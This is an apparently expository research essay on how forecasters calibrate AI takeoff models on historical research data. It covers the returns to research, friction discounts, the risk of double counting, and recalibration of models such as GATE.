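# Double counting frictions in AI takeoff models calibrated on historical data

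## Calibrated parameters, frictions and two ways to miscount them

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence speeds up its own development and then the growth of the whole economy. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Economists who have since put the argument into equations are less certain, because the equations also allow the process to slow down. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish three cases. With a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed supply of computing power, the growth rate of AI technology may fall, stay constant or rise as the technology improves. They call the last case self-sustaining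 acceleration.

Much of the recent literature looks at software alone, because developers can put an improved AI system back to work almost at once, while new chips take years of manufacturing and construction. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step loop in which AI systems add to the AI research workforce, and the larger workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. The first step is already visible at Anthropic, which reports that its AI systems carried out 1% of its research and development on their own in March 2026 and 26% by August, with people supervising only in broad outline. Chan and colleagues estimate that, with research fully automated, a single frontier developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such a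 company employs now. This estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's systems.

Nobody has yet observed fully automated research, so forecasters usually calibrate their models on the record of human researchers improving software in growing numbers. They choose parameters so that the model reproduces this record, then replace the human labour in the model with AI labour and run it forward. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and the computing power for experiments into one quantity of research effort, and explicitly assume that this quantity drives progress whatever its make-up. If that assumption holds, data on human effort can stand in for data on AI effort. But the human record also reflects everything that held those researchers back and everything that helped them.

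### The law of motion

Most of these models rest on an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain the growth of productivity:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × R^λ

In the AI version, A is software efficiency, so doubling A halves the computing power AI needs to reach a given level of performance. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises.

R is research input. In simple versions it is researchers' labour. Broader versions add experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas rather than to train or serve finished models.

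θ (theta) is a speed constant. It converts research into progress, and whatever slows research by the same proportion at every date ends up in it. If paperwork always costs a field a fifth of its progress, its θ is a fifth lower than it would otherwise be.

λ (lambda) measures how strongly the speed of progress responds to more research at one moment. At λ = 1, twice the researchers make twice the progress. At λ = 0.5 it takes four times as many. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes this as the stepping-on-toes effect: people who work at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.

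β (beta) measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find as A rises, which Ord calls fishing-out. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ

The left-hand side is now the proportional growth rate. With a constant amount of research, each doubling of A halves that rate if β = 1 and leaves it unchanged if β = 0.

The most important parameter here is the returns to research, r = λ/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research input doubles. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, show why the ratio takes this form. For the growth rate of A to hold steady, the extra research must exactly offset the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of A. This means r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. A forecaster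 can therefore roughly estimate r from two historical growth rates, without knowing λ or β separately. Cunningham and colleagues regard steady growth as a reasonable benchmark for the past, but they do not expect it to hold if AI pushes research off its steady path.

Now suppose AI does all the research, so R no longer depends on how fast companies can recruit. If doubling efficiency lets the same hardware run twice as many artificial researchers, R grows in proportion to A, and substituting A for R makes the growth rate a constant times A^(λ−β). Each improvement then raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, and lowers it if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant.

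Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and if that pattern continued, progress would become infinite eight months after the start. Physical limits would intervene first, and r must eventually fall below 1 for that reason. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress slows in the first because the work needed for the next doubling grows faster than the workforce, and speeds up in the second because it grows more slowly. The value of r is about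 0.63 in the first version and 1.71 in the second.

The symbol r has different meanings in different papers. Ord uses it for the whole exponent on A after automation, 1 + λ − β, which also has its threshold at 1 but otherwise takes different values. Some authors use r for the return when every research input grows, and others use it for the return when only labour grows. The labour-only return, r_cog, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cognitive labour doubles and compute stays fixed. Where experiment compute matters, r_cog must exceed 1 for software progress to accelerate on fixed hardware, and Chan and colleagues point out that it is lower than the return to raising all inputs together. The two returns are equal if labour is the only input.

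### Frictions, discounts and tailwinds

A friction is anything that makes progress slower than it would be in an idealized model, such as duplicated work, scarce equipment, slow hiring or regulation. A friction discount is a separate reduction that a forecaster applies to a model's parameter or output to account for a friction. For example, a forecaster might estimate r from historical data and then cut it by a quarter because large research teams coordinate badly.

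Whether that cut is legitimate depends on where the parameter came from. An embedded friction already affected the data used to estimate the parameter, so the estimate reflects it. Bad coordination is a clear example. Researchers in the historical record also got in each other's way, and the model represents this with a lower λ.

A calibrated parameter can also contain an embedded tailwind, a favourable condition in the historical data that raised the estimate and may be absent in the forecast. The obvious candidate is fast-growing compute. Erdil and colleagues warn that an analyst who counts only researchers may miss the contribution of growing experiment compute to software progress, and so attribute that contribution to the researchers.

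A commuter faces the same problem. Over the past year, the drive to work has taken 40 minutes on average in ordinary traffic. If the commuter adds 15 minutes for traffic, they arrive 15 minutes early, because the average already includes it. Then the main road closes for repairs. The commuter allows 40 minutes again, reasoning that the average covers delays, and arrives very late because the road was open on every drive in the average. If the commuter had timed the drive only in August, during the school holidays, the average would have included lighter traffic than usual and been too low for September.

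Forecasters can miscount frictions in two ways. They can double count, by subtracting a friction whose effect is already in the historical data, or they can assume the data include a friction that had not yet taken effect when the record ended. Avoiding the first mistake makes the second more tempting, because "history already includes that" correctly answers only some proposed discounts.

When r is near 1, either mistake can make a forecaster predict acceleration instead of slowdown, or the reverse. Suppose historical data give r = 1.2, with λ = 1, and the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes six months. Each later doubling is then about 11% shorter than the one before, and the tenth takes roughly two months. If a forecaster cuts r by 25% to account for frictions, it falls to 0.9. Each doubling is then 8% longer than the last, and the tenth takes a year. If the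 historical estimate already reflected those frictions, the predicted slowdown comes only from counting them twice. If the frictions were absent from the data but will bind in the future, a forecaster who keeps r at 1.2 predicts an acceleration that will not happen. This is a practical worry because published estimates are close to the threshold of 1. The rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts the return to research at about 1, and two of the three uncertainty intervals that Chan and colleagues cite include values on both sides of it.

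A forecaster also can't simply add a new friction to a finished model, because the other parameters were estimated without it. Erdil and colleagues give an example from growth economics. When Charles Jones added a term for the misallocation of resources to a model of productivity, it accounted for some of the growth previously attributed to ideas. The estimated growth of ideas is therefore slower, which lowers r for the same research input. Recalibration means re-estimating the other parameters after adding a friction so that the model still reproduces history.

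### Four frictions that history covers unevenly

Chan and colleagues name four frictions in research itself that work against the feedback loop: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, hard-to-automate tasks, and time-intensive processes. Cunningham and colleagues add political resistance from outside research, noting that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

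Historical data capture diminishing returns better than they capture other frictions. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, sustaining the same rate of progress has taken substantially more research labour over time, and β measures this effect. λ captures duplication among researchers. Discounting again for either one is double counting, at least within the range of research effort that the data span. That limit matters because economists have tested models of this type against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates at issue in a takeoff.

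Compute and data are harder to classify. Past researchers sometimes ran short of both, so the historical record already includes some scarcity. But they also had rapidly growing computing power and a stock of internet text that, by the projection Chan and colleagues cite, will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. For a forecast in which software improves on fixed hardware, the record may therefore include more help from plentiful compute and data than friction from shortages.

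Hard-to-automate tasks slow progress when AI does most of a job quickly but the rest has to wait for people. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) makes AI's effect on any field of research depend on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the remaining bottlenecks. For most of the historical record, AI's share of tasks was close to zero, so hardly any machine work was held up waiting for people. A return to research estimated from those years therefore contains very little information about whether this friction is large or small. Chan and colleagues also find no empirical data on which tasks are likely to resist automation or how much they would constrain progress.

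Time-intensive processes were present in the data, but they may not have been binding. Training a frontier model can take three months or more. That is a minor delay when software efficiency doubles about every six months, as Forethought estimates it recently has, but it becomes the main obstacle if the next doubling is due in a week. Similarly, Ord proves that growth cannot approach infinity at a finite date unless the time taken to complete the whole feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a related gap: the usual models leave out how fast technology improves the ability to use growing amounts of research effort in parallel.

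Forethought argues that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain, for example, would let them train a system with ten times more effective compute in a third of the time. It therefore expects training time to delay an acceleration more than prevent one. That may be right, but the historical value of r can't settle the question, because developers had far less reason to shorten their runs in the period the data covers.

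## What an estimated return to research already contains

Whether an estimate of r already includes a friction depends on how the forecaster derived it from the historical data. The usual method takes a ratio of growth rates, and a few lines of algebra show which frictions that ratio includes.

### The ratio of two growth rates

Let g_A be the growth rate of software efficiency and g_R the growth rate of research input. Both are continuous rates, so something that triples every year grows at ln 3, or about 1.10. In logarithms, the law of motion becomes

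ln g_A = ln θ − β × ln A + λ × ln R

and its derivative over time is

growth rate of g_A = λ × g_R − β × g_A

On a steady growth path the left-hand side is zero, so

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

Cunningham and colleagues derive the same result without assuming that the two exponents are constant. θ drops out because the growth rate of a constant is zero.

When growth isn't steady, the ratio misses r by a predictable amount:

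g_A / g_R = r − (growth rate of g_A) / (β × g_R)

Suppose r is 1.2, β is 0.5 and research input grows at 0.5 a year. If progress was speeding up by 5% a year during the sample, the ratio comes out at 1.0, so a field well above the threshold appears to be exactly at it. If progress was slowing, the ratio comes out higher than r.

The error can be large. For Stockfish, an open-source chess program, Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of efficiency and a daily count of the tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, a ratio of 2.4. A full statistical fit, which doesn't assume steady growth, gave an r of 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15. In this model, a departure from steady growth fades at roughly λ × g_R a year, which is about 9% for Stockfish because the fitted λ was 0.39. A burst of progress like the one in 2020, when Stockfish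 began to evaluate positions with a neural network, can therefore distort the ratio for many years. Research input at AI companies has grown several times faster than Stockfish's testing, so departures there should fade sooner.

### Measuring the growth of research input

The denominator takes more work, because AI research uses several inputs that grow at different rates. Cunningham and colleagues count human researchers (L), experiment compute (E) and the inference compute that runs AI researchers (K), and weight the growth of each by its share S of research spending:

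g_R = S_L × g_L + S_E × g_E + S_K × g_K

Spending shares can serve as weights for research inputs because a company that wants the most research for its money will shift its budget until the last dollar spent on each input buys the same amount of research. If an input takes 60% of the budget, 1% more of it then adds 0.6% to research effort. Companies may misjudge what their inputs are worth, but their budgets still reflect what they believe. An analyst who knows only total spending can subtract the growth of input prices from the growth of spending to get the same g_R.

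The formula assumes that doubling all the inputs doubles R, which is harmless because R has no natural unit. If twice the people with twice the computers make less than twice the progress, λ accounts for the shortfall.

Suppose a laboratory spends 40% of its research budget on people, whose number grows at 0.7 a year, and 60% on experiment compute, which grows at 1.2. Weighted by those budget shares, research input grows at 1.0 a year. If software efficiency grows at 1.1, r is 1.1/1.0, or 1.1. An analyst who counted only the people would get 1.1/0.7, or about 1.57. Roughly 30% of that figure comes from compute growing faster than the number of people.

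In their own calibration, Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing weights for people and experiments, because both inputs roughly tripled each year, as did software efficiency, so any weighting gives a ratio of ln 3 divided by ln 3, or 1. Including inference compute could change this result. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, a continuous rate of about 9.2 a year. There is no public figure for this input's share of research spending, but if it were 5%, g_R would rise from 1.10 to about 1.50, and the ratio would drop to 0.73 until the extra effort led to faster progress. Cunningham and colleagues leave this surge out, partly because their figure for software progress dates from 2024.

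### Why duplicated work must not count twice

Researchers achieved the historical g_A despite duplicated work and rising difficulty, so r already reflects both. A forecaster can easily deduct duplication a second time by multiplying a return of 1.4 from one source by a λ of 0.6 from another, reasoning that duplication will waste part of the extra effort.

The consequences show up in how long successive doublings of efficiency take. After full automation on fixed hardware, cognitive labour grows in proportion to A while compute stands still. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(p−β), where p is the response of progress to cognitive labour alone. It is smaller than λ if compute matters too: with λ at 0.6 and labour carrying half the weight in research effort, p is 0.3. Since r_cog equals p/β, each doubling takes

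2^(p × (1/r_cog − 1))

times as long as the one before.

With r_cog at 1.4 and p at 0.3, each doubling takes 94% as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If the forecaster multiplies r_cog by 0.6, r_cog falls to 0.84 and each doubling takes 104% as long as the last, so progress slows down. After ten doublings, the doubling time is 55% of its starting value in the correct calculation and 149% in the mistaken one.

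λ has not vanished from the correct version. It is in p, where it governs how quickly progress speeds up. If researchers never duplicated each other's work, λ would be 1, p would be 0.5, and with the same r_cog each doubling would take 91% as long as the last. Duplication makes the acceleration gentler, but it can't turn it into a slowdown while r_cog stays above 1.

The same mistake is possible with an older estimate. In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated β at about 3.1 for the whole American economy, assuming that λ was 1. That gives an r of about 0.32. If λ is really 0.5, the same growth rates imply a β of about 1.55, and r is still 0.32. Halving r to reflect the lower λ would be wrong, because the β of 3.1 is right only if λ is 1.

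λ itself can rarely be estimated from historical data. When research input and efficiency both grow at steady rates, a λ of 1 with a β of 0.8 fits exactly as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.4. Erdil and colleagues measured the size of this problem in the American data, where productivity and the number of researchers have a correlation of 0.974. They found that 67 years of observations are only about as useful as three for separating λ from β. Their best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, which makes it almost uninformative. Their estimate of r was much more precise, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, once they excluded the unrealistic fits in which more research slowed progress.

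A modeller who needs a value for λ can take one from another source, provided they adjust β to keep r = λ/β at its estimated value. For example, *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and its effects on the economy, sets λ to 0.4 and uses an estimated return of 1.25, so β is 0.4/1.25, or 0.32. This accounts for duplication in full without changing the estimated return.

Timing depends heavily on λ. Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress would accelerate with an average λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01. They take these values from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 article by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that covers three fields of AI research. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and progress is ten times faster after about a year and a half. But a λ above 1 means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the speed of progress, whereas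 duplicated work would make the speed less than double. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and trust the ratio of λ to β more.

If that ratio stays at about 1.39 and λ is lowered to 0.4, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last. With the same starting point, a tenfold speed-up then takes about four and a half years and 30 doublings, compared with eight or nine doublings for Chan and colleagues. Thirty doublings are a billionfold gain in efficiency, and software may well reach physical limits before then. Evidence that researchers duplicate work is therefore a good reason to expect a slower acceleration, but not a reason to lower r.

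### Constant waste and growing waste

A constant drag such as paperwork lowers θ and leaves no trace in r. If it takes a fifth of researchers' hours every year, useful effort is 0.8 × R, and the law of motion becomes

g_A = θ × 0.8^λ × A^(−β) × R^λ

Useful effort grows at the same rate as total effort, so the paperwork doesn't change g_A / g_R. If λ is 0.6, the paperwork lowers the measured θ by about 13%.

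*GATE* sets its constant θ last, at the value that makes the model produce software growth of 70% a year from $5 billion of annual research spending. θ therefore already reflects any such losses that took a steady share of that money. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that θ affects how fast growth is, while r determines whether it speeds up or dies away. A forecaster who believes that AI researchers will escape the paperwork can raise θ by about 14%, which speeds up every later stage in the same proportion. It would be a mistake to raise r for that reason, or to lower it because the paperwork will continue.

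A friction that gets worse during the sample lowers the measured r. Suppose the true return is 1.2 and research input grows at 0.5 a year, but each year's effort is a little less useful than the last, which reduces the growth rate of effective input by 0.1, to 0.4. Efficiency then grows at 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.48 a year, and an analyst who sees only the raw input calculates a return of 0.48/0.5 = 0.96. Because this is below 1, the field looks as if it will slow down, although its true return implies acceleration. A friction that eased at the same pace would raise the measured r to 1.44.

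The right figure for a forecast depends on what caused the erosion. It may have grown with time, for example because regulators added new requirements every year regardless of how much research anyone did. If automation then raises the growth of research input to 2 a year and requirements keep accumulating at the old rate, the loss is comparatively small and the return is 1.14. The erosion may instead have grown with the size of the field, for example because larger teams need more coordination. In that case, more research effort brings more erosion, and 0.96 remains correct. The two growth rates alone can't distinguish these cases, because time and size increase together in a steadily growing field. Comparing large and small teams in the same year would help.

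### What publication counts measure

The early estimates for AI software use counts of publications or their authors, mainly because little else was available. Erdil and colleagues, whose survey set out most of the methods in use, had only an average rate of progress over several years for four software fields, rather than yearly efficiency data. They combined it with the number of unique authors publishing on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of research papers.

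Each field has only one observation, so ordinary statistical fitting is impossible. The estimates instead come from Bayesian inference, which starts from a vague prior with a 90% probability that r lies between about 0.03 and 37.5, then updates it on that observation. The prior makes steady exponential growth the typical outcome, so the estimates for the AI fields are close to the simple ratio. The estimate is 1.44 against a ratio of 1.45 in computer vision, and 1.58 against 1.66 in reinforcement learning. One data point narrows the range considerably, but it can't show whether the law of motion fits the field.

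Ho and Whitfill applied the same method to publication data for AI in 2025 and added language models. The table gives the medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. Their median for reinforcement learning is inferred from the range Chan and colleagues report, whose lower end is 1.2.

| Field | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024 | Ho and Whitfill, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) |
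| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | about 1.2 (0.38 to 2.71) |
| Language models | no estimate | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) |
| Programs for logical satisfiability problems | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | no estimate |
| Linear programming | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | no estimate |

All the medians are above 1, but among the AI fields only the interval for language models lies wholly above 1. The estimates depend heavily on their denominator, the growth in the number of authors. Programs for satisfiability problems, which look for a way to make a logical formula true, doubled in efficiency every two years, compared with every nine months in computer vision. Their estimated return is still more than twice as high, because the number of authors grew by only about 8% a year, against roughly 64% in vision. If the author count for such a small field misses contributors, the high return may be an artefact.

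Any count of researchers can miss people who contributed. For example, language models rely on residual connections, a way of passing information around a layer of a neural network. Ho and Whitfill point out that this idea came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers omits that work. If the missing researchers are a constant fraction of the total, the omission doesn't bias r, for the same reason that constant waste doesn't. It does bias r if their number grows at a different rate. Suppose the counted authors grow at 0.6 a year and an equally important group outside the count grows at 0.3. True input then grows at 0.45, so the measured return is a quarter too low. Ho and Whitfill suspect an error in this direction when analysts count only the staff and computers of AI companies, because academic research has probably grown more slowly. Chan and colleagues add that a count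 can be too broad if it includes people who contribute nothing to the progress being measured.

Publication counts also weight every author equally. If a boom draws in people who contribute less on average, effective effort grows more slowly than the count, and the measured r falls as described above. The counts also leave out compute. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, possibly because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas, and any such help raises the measured r. A paper-based r therefore already includes at least one friction that lowers it and one benefit that raises it, both of unknown size.

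### Staff and spending as alternatives

Counting staff at AI companies comes closer to counting the people who build frontier models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) uses a growth rate of 0.86 a year, based on OpenAI's headcount and on data for AI laboratories since ChatGPT. But headcount includes people who do no research. If the number of sales staff grows faster than the number of researchers, g_R is too high and r is too low. Headcount also leaves compute out of the denominator, as publication counts do.

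Measuring research input by spending includes compute, but the spending then has to be adjusted for changing prices. Computing power gets cheaper quickly while wages don't, and Cunningham and colleagues find no ready-made price index for this mixture. An analyst who corrects only for general inflation will underestimate how much more computing the same budget buys over time, and will therefore underestimate the growth in research input and overestimate r. Rising pay for researchers has the opposite effect. Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate from laboratory labour and compute together, which matters mainly for whether scarce compute deserves a separate discount.

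Even a perfect count of inputs would not establish whether they caused the progress. A ratio of growth rates can be calculated for any two things that grow, even if neither affects the other. In the American productivity data, Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the measured research input had no effect, though they could easily reject it in the Stockfish data. Causation may also run backwards, if people move into a field because it is already advancing quickly.

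### Choosing what counts as progress

The numerator can change r even more. Tadepalli collects four estimates of how fast AI efficiency has grown, and dividing each by the same 0.86 gives very different returns:

| Measure of progress | Growth per year | Implied return |
|---|---|---|
| Inference compute for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Training compute for fixed performance in language models | 0.99 | 1.15 |
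| Training compute for fixed performance in image classification | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Language-model improvements that help equally at every scale | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The last figure is so low because it leaves out most of the efficiency gains researchers achieved. The study behind it traced a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which changes that help mainly in large training runs supplied a factor of about 2,700. Only a factor of 2.6 was independent of scale. If the scale-dependent gains are included, growth in training compute raises the estimate of r. Excluding them may make the estimate too low. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers had every reason to look for methods suited to large runs while compute was growing, and might have found others if it had not been.

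Training efficiency and inference efficiency also affect the feedback loop differently. More efficient inference directly increases the number of AI researchers that fixed hardware can run. More efficient training yields a more capable system, and Chan and colleagues must also assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion. The reinforcement learning figures instead measure how much experience a system needs to learn a task. A return of 1 is the exact boundary between acceleration and slowdown only when A is inference efficiency or when some such proportionality holds.

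Tadepalli, who is most interested in inference, pools the four growth rates and gets an efficiency return of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, the return is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The capability estimate is based on growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. It measures how fast the ceiling on research rises, where the ceiling is the most research possible if AI labour were unlimited but some tasks still needed people. Both estimates use the same input growth of 0.86, so they differ only because they measure different outputs. Acceleration in this model requires both returns to exceed 1, so a high capability return can't make up for a low efficiency return.

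The capability and efficiency returns also contain different frictions. Tasks that only humans can do lower the capability return but don't directly affect the efficiency return. Adding a separate allowance for these tasks would therefore double count them in a forecast that already imposes the capability condition, but not in one that relies on efficiency alone.

### Where common frictions sit

The table assumes a return estimated from several years of steady growth, with AI doing little of the research. Slow hiring kept R, and therefore A, from growing faster, but both growth rates in the ratio already reflect the researchers companies hired, so slow hiring is in neither parameter. Once research input consists of copies of AI systems, recruitment no longer limits its growth, and no discount for slow hiring is needed.

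| Friction | Present in the sample? | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers duplicate each other's work | Yes | r, through λ |
| Improvements get harder to find | Yes | r, through β |
| Paperwork takes a constant share of time | Yes | θ |
| Average quality of recruits falls as the field grows | Probably | r, if the input is a count of people |
| Slow hiring | Yes | Neither; it limits the growth of R |
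| Scarce experiment compute | Partly; supply was growing fast | r, mixed with a tailwind if the input leaves out compute |
| Training runs that take months | Yes, but they seldom set the pace | θ, to the extent that they caused a constant proportional delay |
| Tasks that only people can do | Hardly; people did nearly all the work | Neither, in a return based on efficiency |
| Coordination limits in workforces far larger than any so far | No | Neither |
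| Regulation introduced after the sample ends | No | Neither |

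## How to add a friction to a calibrated model without breaking its fit to history

Many frictions already exist but will change in size. Researchers at AI companies already lose time waiting for approvals and computers, and automation may make those delays slow progress more or less than they do now. To allow for the change, a forecaster has to compare how much the friction will slow progress with how much it did in the past, because the calibrated speed already includes the past slowdown.

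### The correction factor

Suppose a friction cost a share f_h of potential speed in the historical data and will cost a share f_f in the forecast. Potential speed is how fast the field would advance, with the same research input and the same software, if the friction vanished. Then

historical speed = potential speed × (1 − f_h)

forecast speed = potential speed × (1 − f_f)

Dividing one equation by the other eliminates potential speed, which nobody has observed:

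forecast speed = historical speed × (1 − f_f) / (1 − f_h)

The same factor applies when research input grows, because the historical friction stays built into the calibrated model at every level of input. The common mistake is to multiply by 1 − f_f alone. The table shows the difference for a friction that removed 30% of potential speed in the historical data.

| Friction in the forecast | Correct factor | Factor if double counted |
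|---|---|---|
| 30%, unchanged | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 40%, because it gets worse | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 20%, because AI relieves it | 1.14 | 0.80 |

The double-counted factor is 30% too low in every row because the forecaster always leaves out the same division by 0.7. When AI relieves the friction, progress should speed up, but the double-counted factor slows it down. If the friction hardly existed in the historical data, f_h is close to zero and the plain discount is correct.

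In a software feedback loop on fixed hardware, the factor multiplies the speed constant θ, so it lengthens or shortens every stage by the same proportion. If the calibrated model takes 24 months to reach some level of efficiency, it takes 28 months when the friction rises to 40% and 21 months when it falls to 20%. A forecaster who double counts the friction by applying the full 40% to the calibrated model gets 40 months.

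Both shares refer to speed, but time sheets and staff surveys measure lost effort. The exponent λ converts lost effort into lost speed, as it did for paperwork. With λ at 0.4, a 20% loss of effort enters the formula as a friction of 8.5%. When several frictions change and each slows whatever progress the others allow, the forecaster multiplies their factors. An unchanged friction has a factor of 1, so its size doesn't matter.

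Some frictions grow with speed. In *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), compressing AI adoption into 30% of the time raises the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good from 8% to 26%. In such cases f_f depends on the forecast it is supposed to correct, so the forecaster has to find a speed and a friction that are consistent with each other. Suppose potential speed was 100 and the friction reduced it by 30%, so actual speed was 70. AI then doubles potential speed to 200, and the friction rises by ten percentage points for each doubling of actual speed. Keeping the friction at 30% gives a speed of 140, which is too high. Raising it to 40% gives 120, which is slightly too low because actual speed has not fully doubled. The consistent answer is a speed of about 124, with a friction of 38%.

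### Testing the corrected model on known progress

Anyone with the model can check for double counting by running the new version over the years used for calibration, with the added friction at its historical size. The model reproduced history before the forecaster added the friction, and it should still do so afterward. If it double counts the friction, it will predict less progress than actually occurred.

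Forecasters don't always run this kind of test. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a model of when AI would outperform the best human programmers at an AI company. It included a multiplier for how much AI tools speed up research, where 1 means no effect. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a physicist who writes as titotal ran the model backwards. The multiplier fell from about 1.1 in the present to about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean AI tools were slowing research by 40% at the time. One of the forecasters had estimated that the tools of 2022 to 2024 sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

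The group's reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), traces the problem to a bug. The multiplier was meant to rise from 1.1 to 8.5, and the code interpolated between those two numbers instead of between the gains above 1, which are 0.1 and 7.5. Halfway through the forecast, the multiplier was therefore 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. Fixing this alone delayed the median forecast by nine months. The group acknowledges that running the model backwards before publication, which it had not done, would have exposed the bug.

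That error exaggerated a speed-up and double counting exaggerates a drag, but the same test can detect both. The test can also give false reassurance. One version of the model fitted the earliest data better with the bug than without it, because the bug made past research too slow, which offset an assumed rate of progress that was too fast for those years. The group also argues that such tests should not be decisive, since the data are few and noisy and the trend may have changed. That is a reasonable defence of a forecast that deliberately departs from the past, but not of a model that fitted the past until the forecaster added a discount for something that was already happening then.

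### Recalibrating *GATE*

A model that fails the test can be fixed by recalibrating it. The software part of *GATE* is a useful example because its appendix gives every step of the original calibration. Epoch AI (2026), which built the model, lists calibration with real-world data as future work, so the numbers here are better for illustrating the procedure than for predicting the future.

*GATE* uses the usual law of motion but measures research input as annual spending in dollars. The paper gives the exponent λ as both 0.4 and 0.14 because the two values apply to different inputs. The exponent on researchers' labour is 0.4, which *GATE* bases loosely on the Stockfish estimate by Erdil and colleagues. *GATE* assumes that 1% more spending buys only about 0.35% more labour, so the exponent on dollars, which the equation uses, is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. One table lists 0.0625 as the default and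 0.14 as the bottom of the range, but these entries are evidently swapped, since the paper's calculation of θ works only with 0.14.

The model's β of 0.32 is based on the labour figure, because the return of 1.25 used to derive it also refers to labour. Dividing 0.14 by 0.32 gives a return on dollars of only 0.44, which isn't comparable with the threshold of 1 for labour because the units differ.

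With A set to 1 at the start of 2025, the model's initial growth of 70% a year on $5 billion of spending requires

θ = 0.70 × (5,000,000,000)^(−0.14) ≈ 0.0307

A user who kept this θ but put 0.4 in the exponent would get growth of more than 23,000% a year.

Suppose a forecaster decides that *GATE* neglects a friction that reduces potential speed by 20%, and multiplies the right-hand side of the law of motion by 0.8. If θ stays at 0.0307, growth in the base year falls to 56%, and the model no longer matches the 70% to which it was calibrated. Recalibration divides θ by 0.8, which raises it to 0.0384 and restores growth of 70%. Potential speed is now 87.5% a year, which the friction reduces by a fifth. If the friction later rises to 30%, growth under otherwise identical conditions is 87.5% × 0.7, or about 61%. Multiplying the original model's 70% by the correction factor of 0.7/0.8 gives the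 same result, so the recalibrated model needs no further correction.

A test over many years can fail to show that a model needs recalibrating if it compares only growth rates. Slower progress leaves more of the easy improvements for later, so growth gradually recovers. Suppose research labour grows at 0.56 a year, which in the original model keeps efficiency growing at a steady 70%. With the friction added and θ unchanged, growth starts at 56% but reaches about 65% after five years and 68% after ten. By then growth is close to the original 70%, but efficiency is 46% too low. The forecaster should therefore compare levels of efficiency, or growth in the first few years.

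Frictions that enter through an exponent need even more care. *GATE* suggests lowering λ to represent research that depends on scarce human labour. If a user lowers λ from 0.14 to 0.10 and leaves θ alone, growth in the base year drops from 70% to 29%. If *GATE* measured spending in billions of dollars and θ were set to match, the same change would lower growth only to 66%. Because the size of the drop depends on the currency unit, it can't be a fact about research. Once θ is recalibrated for the lower λ, growth starts at 70% with either unit, and the model differs from the original only in how strongly growth responds to changes in spending.

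*GATE* already recalibrates in another part of the model. When users add a fixed resource such as land, which limits how much the economy can grow, *GATE* adjusts overall productivity so that the simulation still starts from the same gross world product.

### Why a good fit doesn't reveal the size of the friction

The recalibrated model fits the historical data with a friction of 20%, but it would fit equally well with any other figure, because the data determine only the product of potential speed and 1 − f_h. All three combinations in the table reproduce growth of 70% a year.

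| Potential growth | Friction in the data | Growth if friction stays the same | Growth if AI halves friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10% | 70% | 74% |
| 100% | 30% | 70% | 85% |
| 140% | 50% | 70% | 105% |

Forecasters can ignore this problem if they expect the friction to stay the same. But if they expect AI to halve it, their models could predict growth that is anywhere from slightly to 50% faster, and more years of data on total growth won't narrow that range.

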